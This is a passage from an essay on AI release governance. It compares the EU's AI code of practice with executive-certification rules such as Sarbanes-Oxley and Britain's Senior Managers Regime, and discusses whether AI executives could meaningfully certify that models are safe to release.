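The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict or recall a model. None of the three American states has a comparable power. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for American regulators to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

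The code also assigns responsibility more precisely than the American laws do. A signatory must give named functions, such as owning a risk or monitoring how the company manages it, to particular executives or bodies. But none of these executives or bodies has to sign a statement that the model is safe to release.

### Executives who must sign

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders said they had not known about the false accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company must now sign a statement certifying each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in those controls.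 Wilfully certifying a false report can bring a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The words "to their knowledge" still allow executives to claim they didn't know. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five of his former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, and several testified that he had directed it. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

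Research on the act's effects is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied several hundred large companies whose executives had to certify their accounts in the summer of 2002. They found no significant reaction in share prices, whether or not the executives signed on time. Investors may already have known which accounts to trust, or may have thought the signatures meant little.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their earnings less through accounting estimates but more through real decisions, such as cutting research to meet a target. The act changed many things at once, so its requirement that executives certify financial reports may not have caused either change. Still, the pattern suggests that if executives had to certify public AI releases, companies might take more of their risks in limited trials or internal use,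 which the certificate would not cover.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, relies less on a signature at a particular moment and more on a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers could avoid penalties by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Now, if the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who did not know about the problem may have to explain why not. The regulators still have to prove their case, because the government dropped a plan to make managers prove their innocence.

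A British case from 2023 closely parallels consultation before a release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly and locked many of them out of their accounts. The main supplier, which belonged to the same corporate group as TSB, had given assurances that it was ready, and Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, relied on them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check those assurances. The supplier's written confirmation did not protect him, partly because it depended on work that was still unfinished.

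When the Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey did not measure whether banks had become safer. Penalties against senior managers have been rare. This may mean that the regime deters misconduct, or that managers can easily document reasonable steps afterwards.

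Critics object that people who have to sign protect themselves by making others sign first. Before certifying the accounts, many American chief executives have division heads and finance managers sign sub-certifications vouching for their own figures, and those managers may ask the same of their staff. The chief executive can then argue that dozens of people assured her everything was correct, much as an AI executive might cite five outside tests.

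Sub-certifications can also be useful. A manager who has to sign may take more care over figures she would otherwise have passed on, and investigators can later see who vouched for what. Sub-certifications dilute responsibility mainly if a court accepts the signatures as a substitute for the chief executive's own judgement. Sarbanes-Oxley makes that harder, because the chief executive also certifies the controls that produced the signatures. Britain's approach is stricter. Its regulators normally expect one person to hold each responsibility, and if two people share one, each is accountable for all of it. Chockler and Halpern's measure treats two people who each had a veto the same way.

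An AI company that copied the American practice would probably ask its outside testers for signed statements, but careful testers would certify very little. The British institute could not have vouched for GPT-5.5's final safeguards because it was never able to test them, and Apollo would not have given any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. If an executive had to attach these statements to her own certificate, she would be signing a document that listed what nobody had checked.
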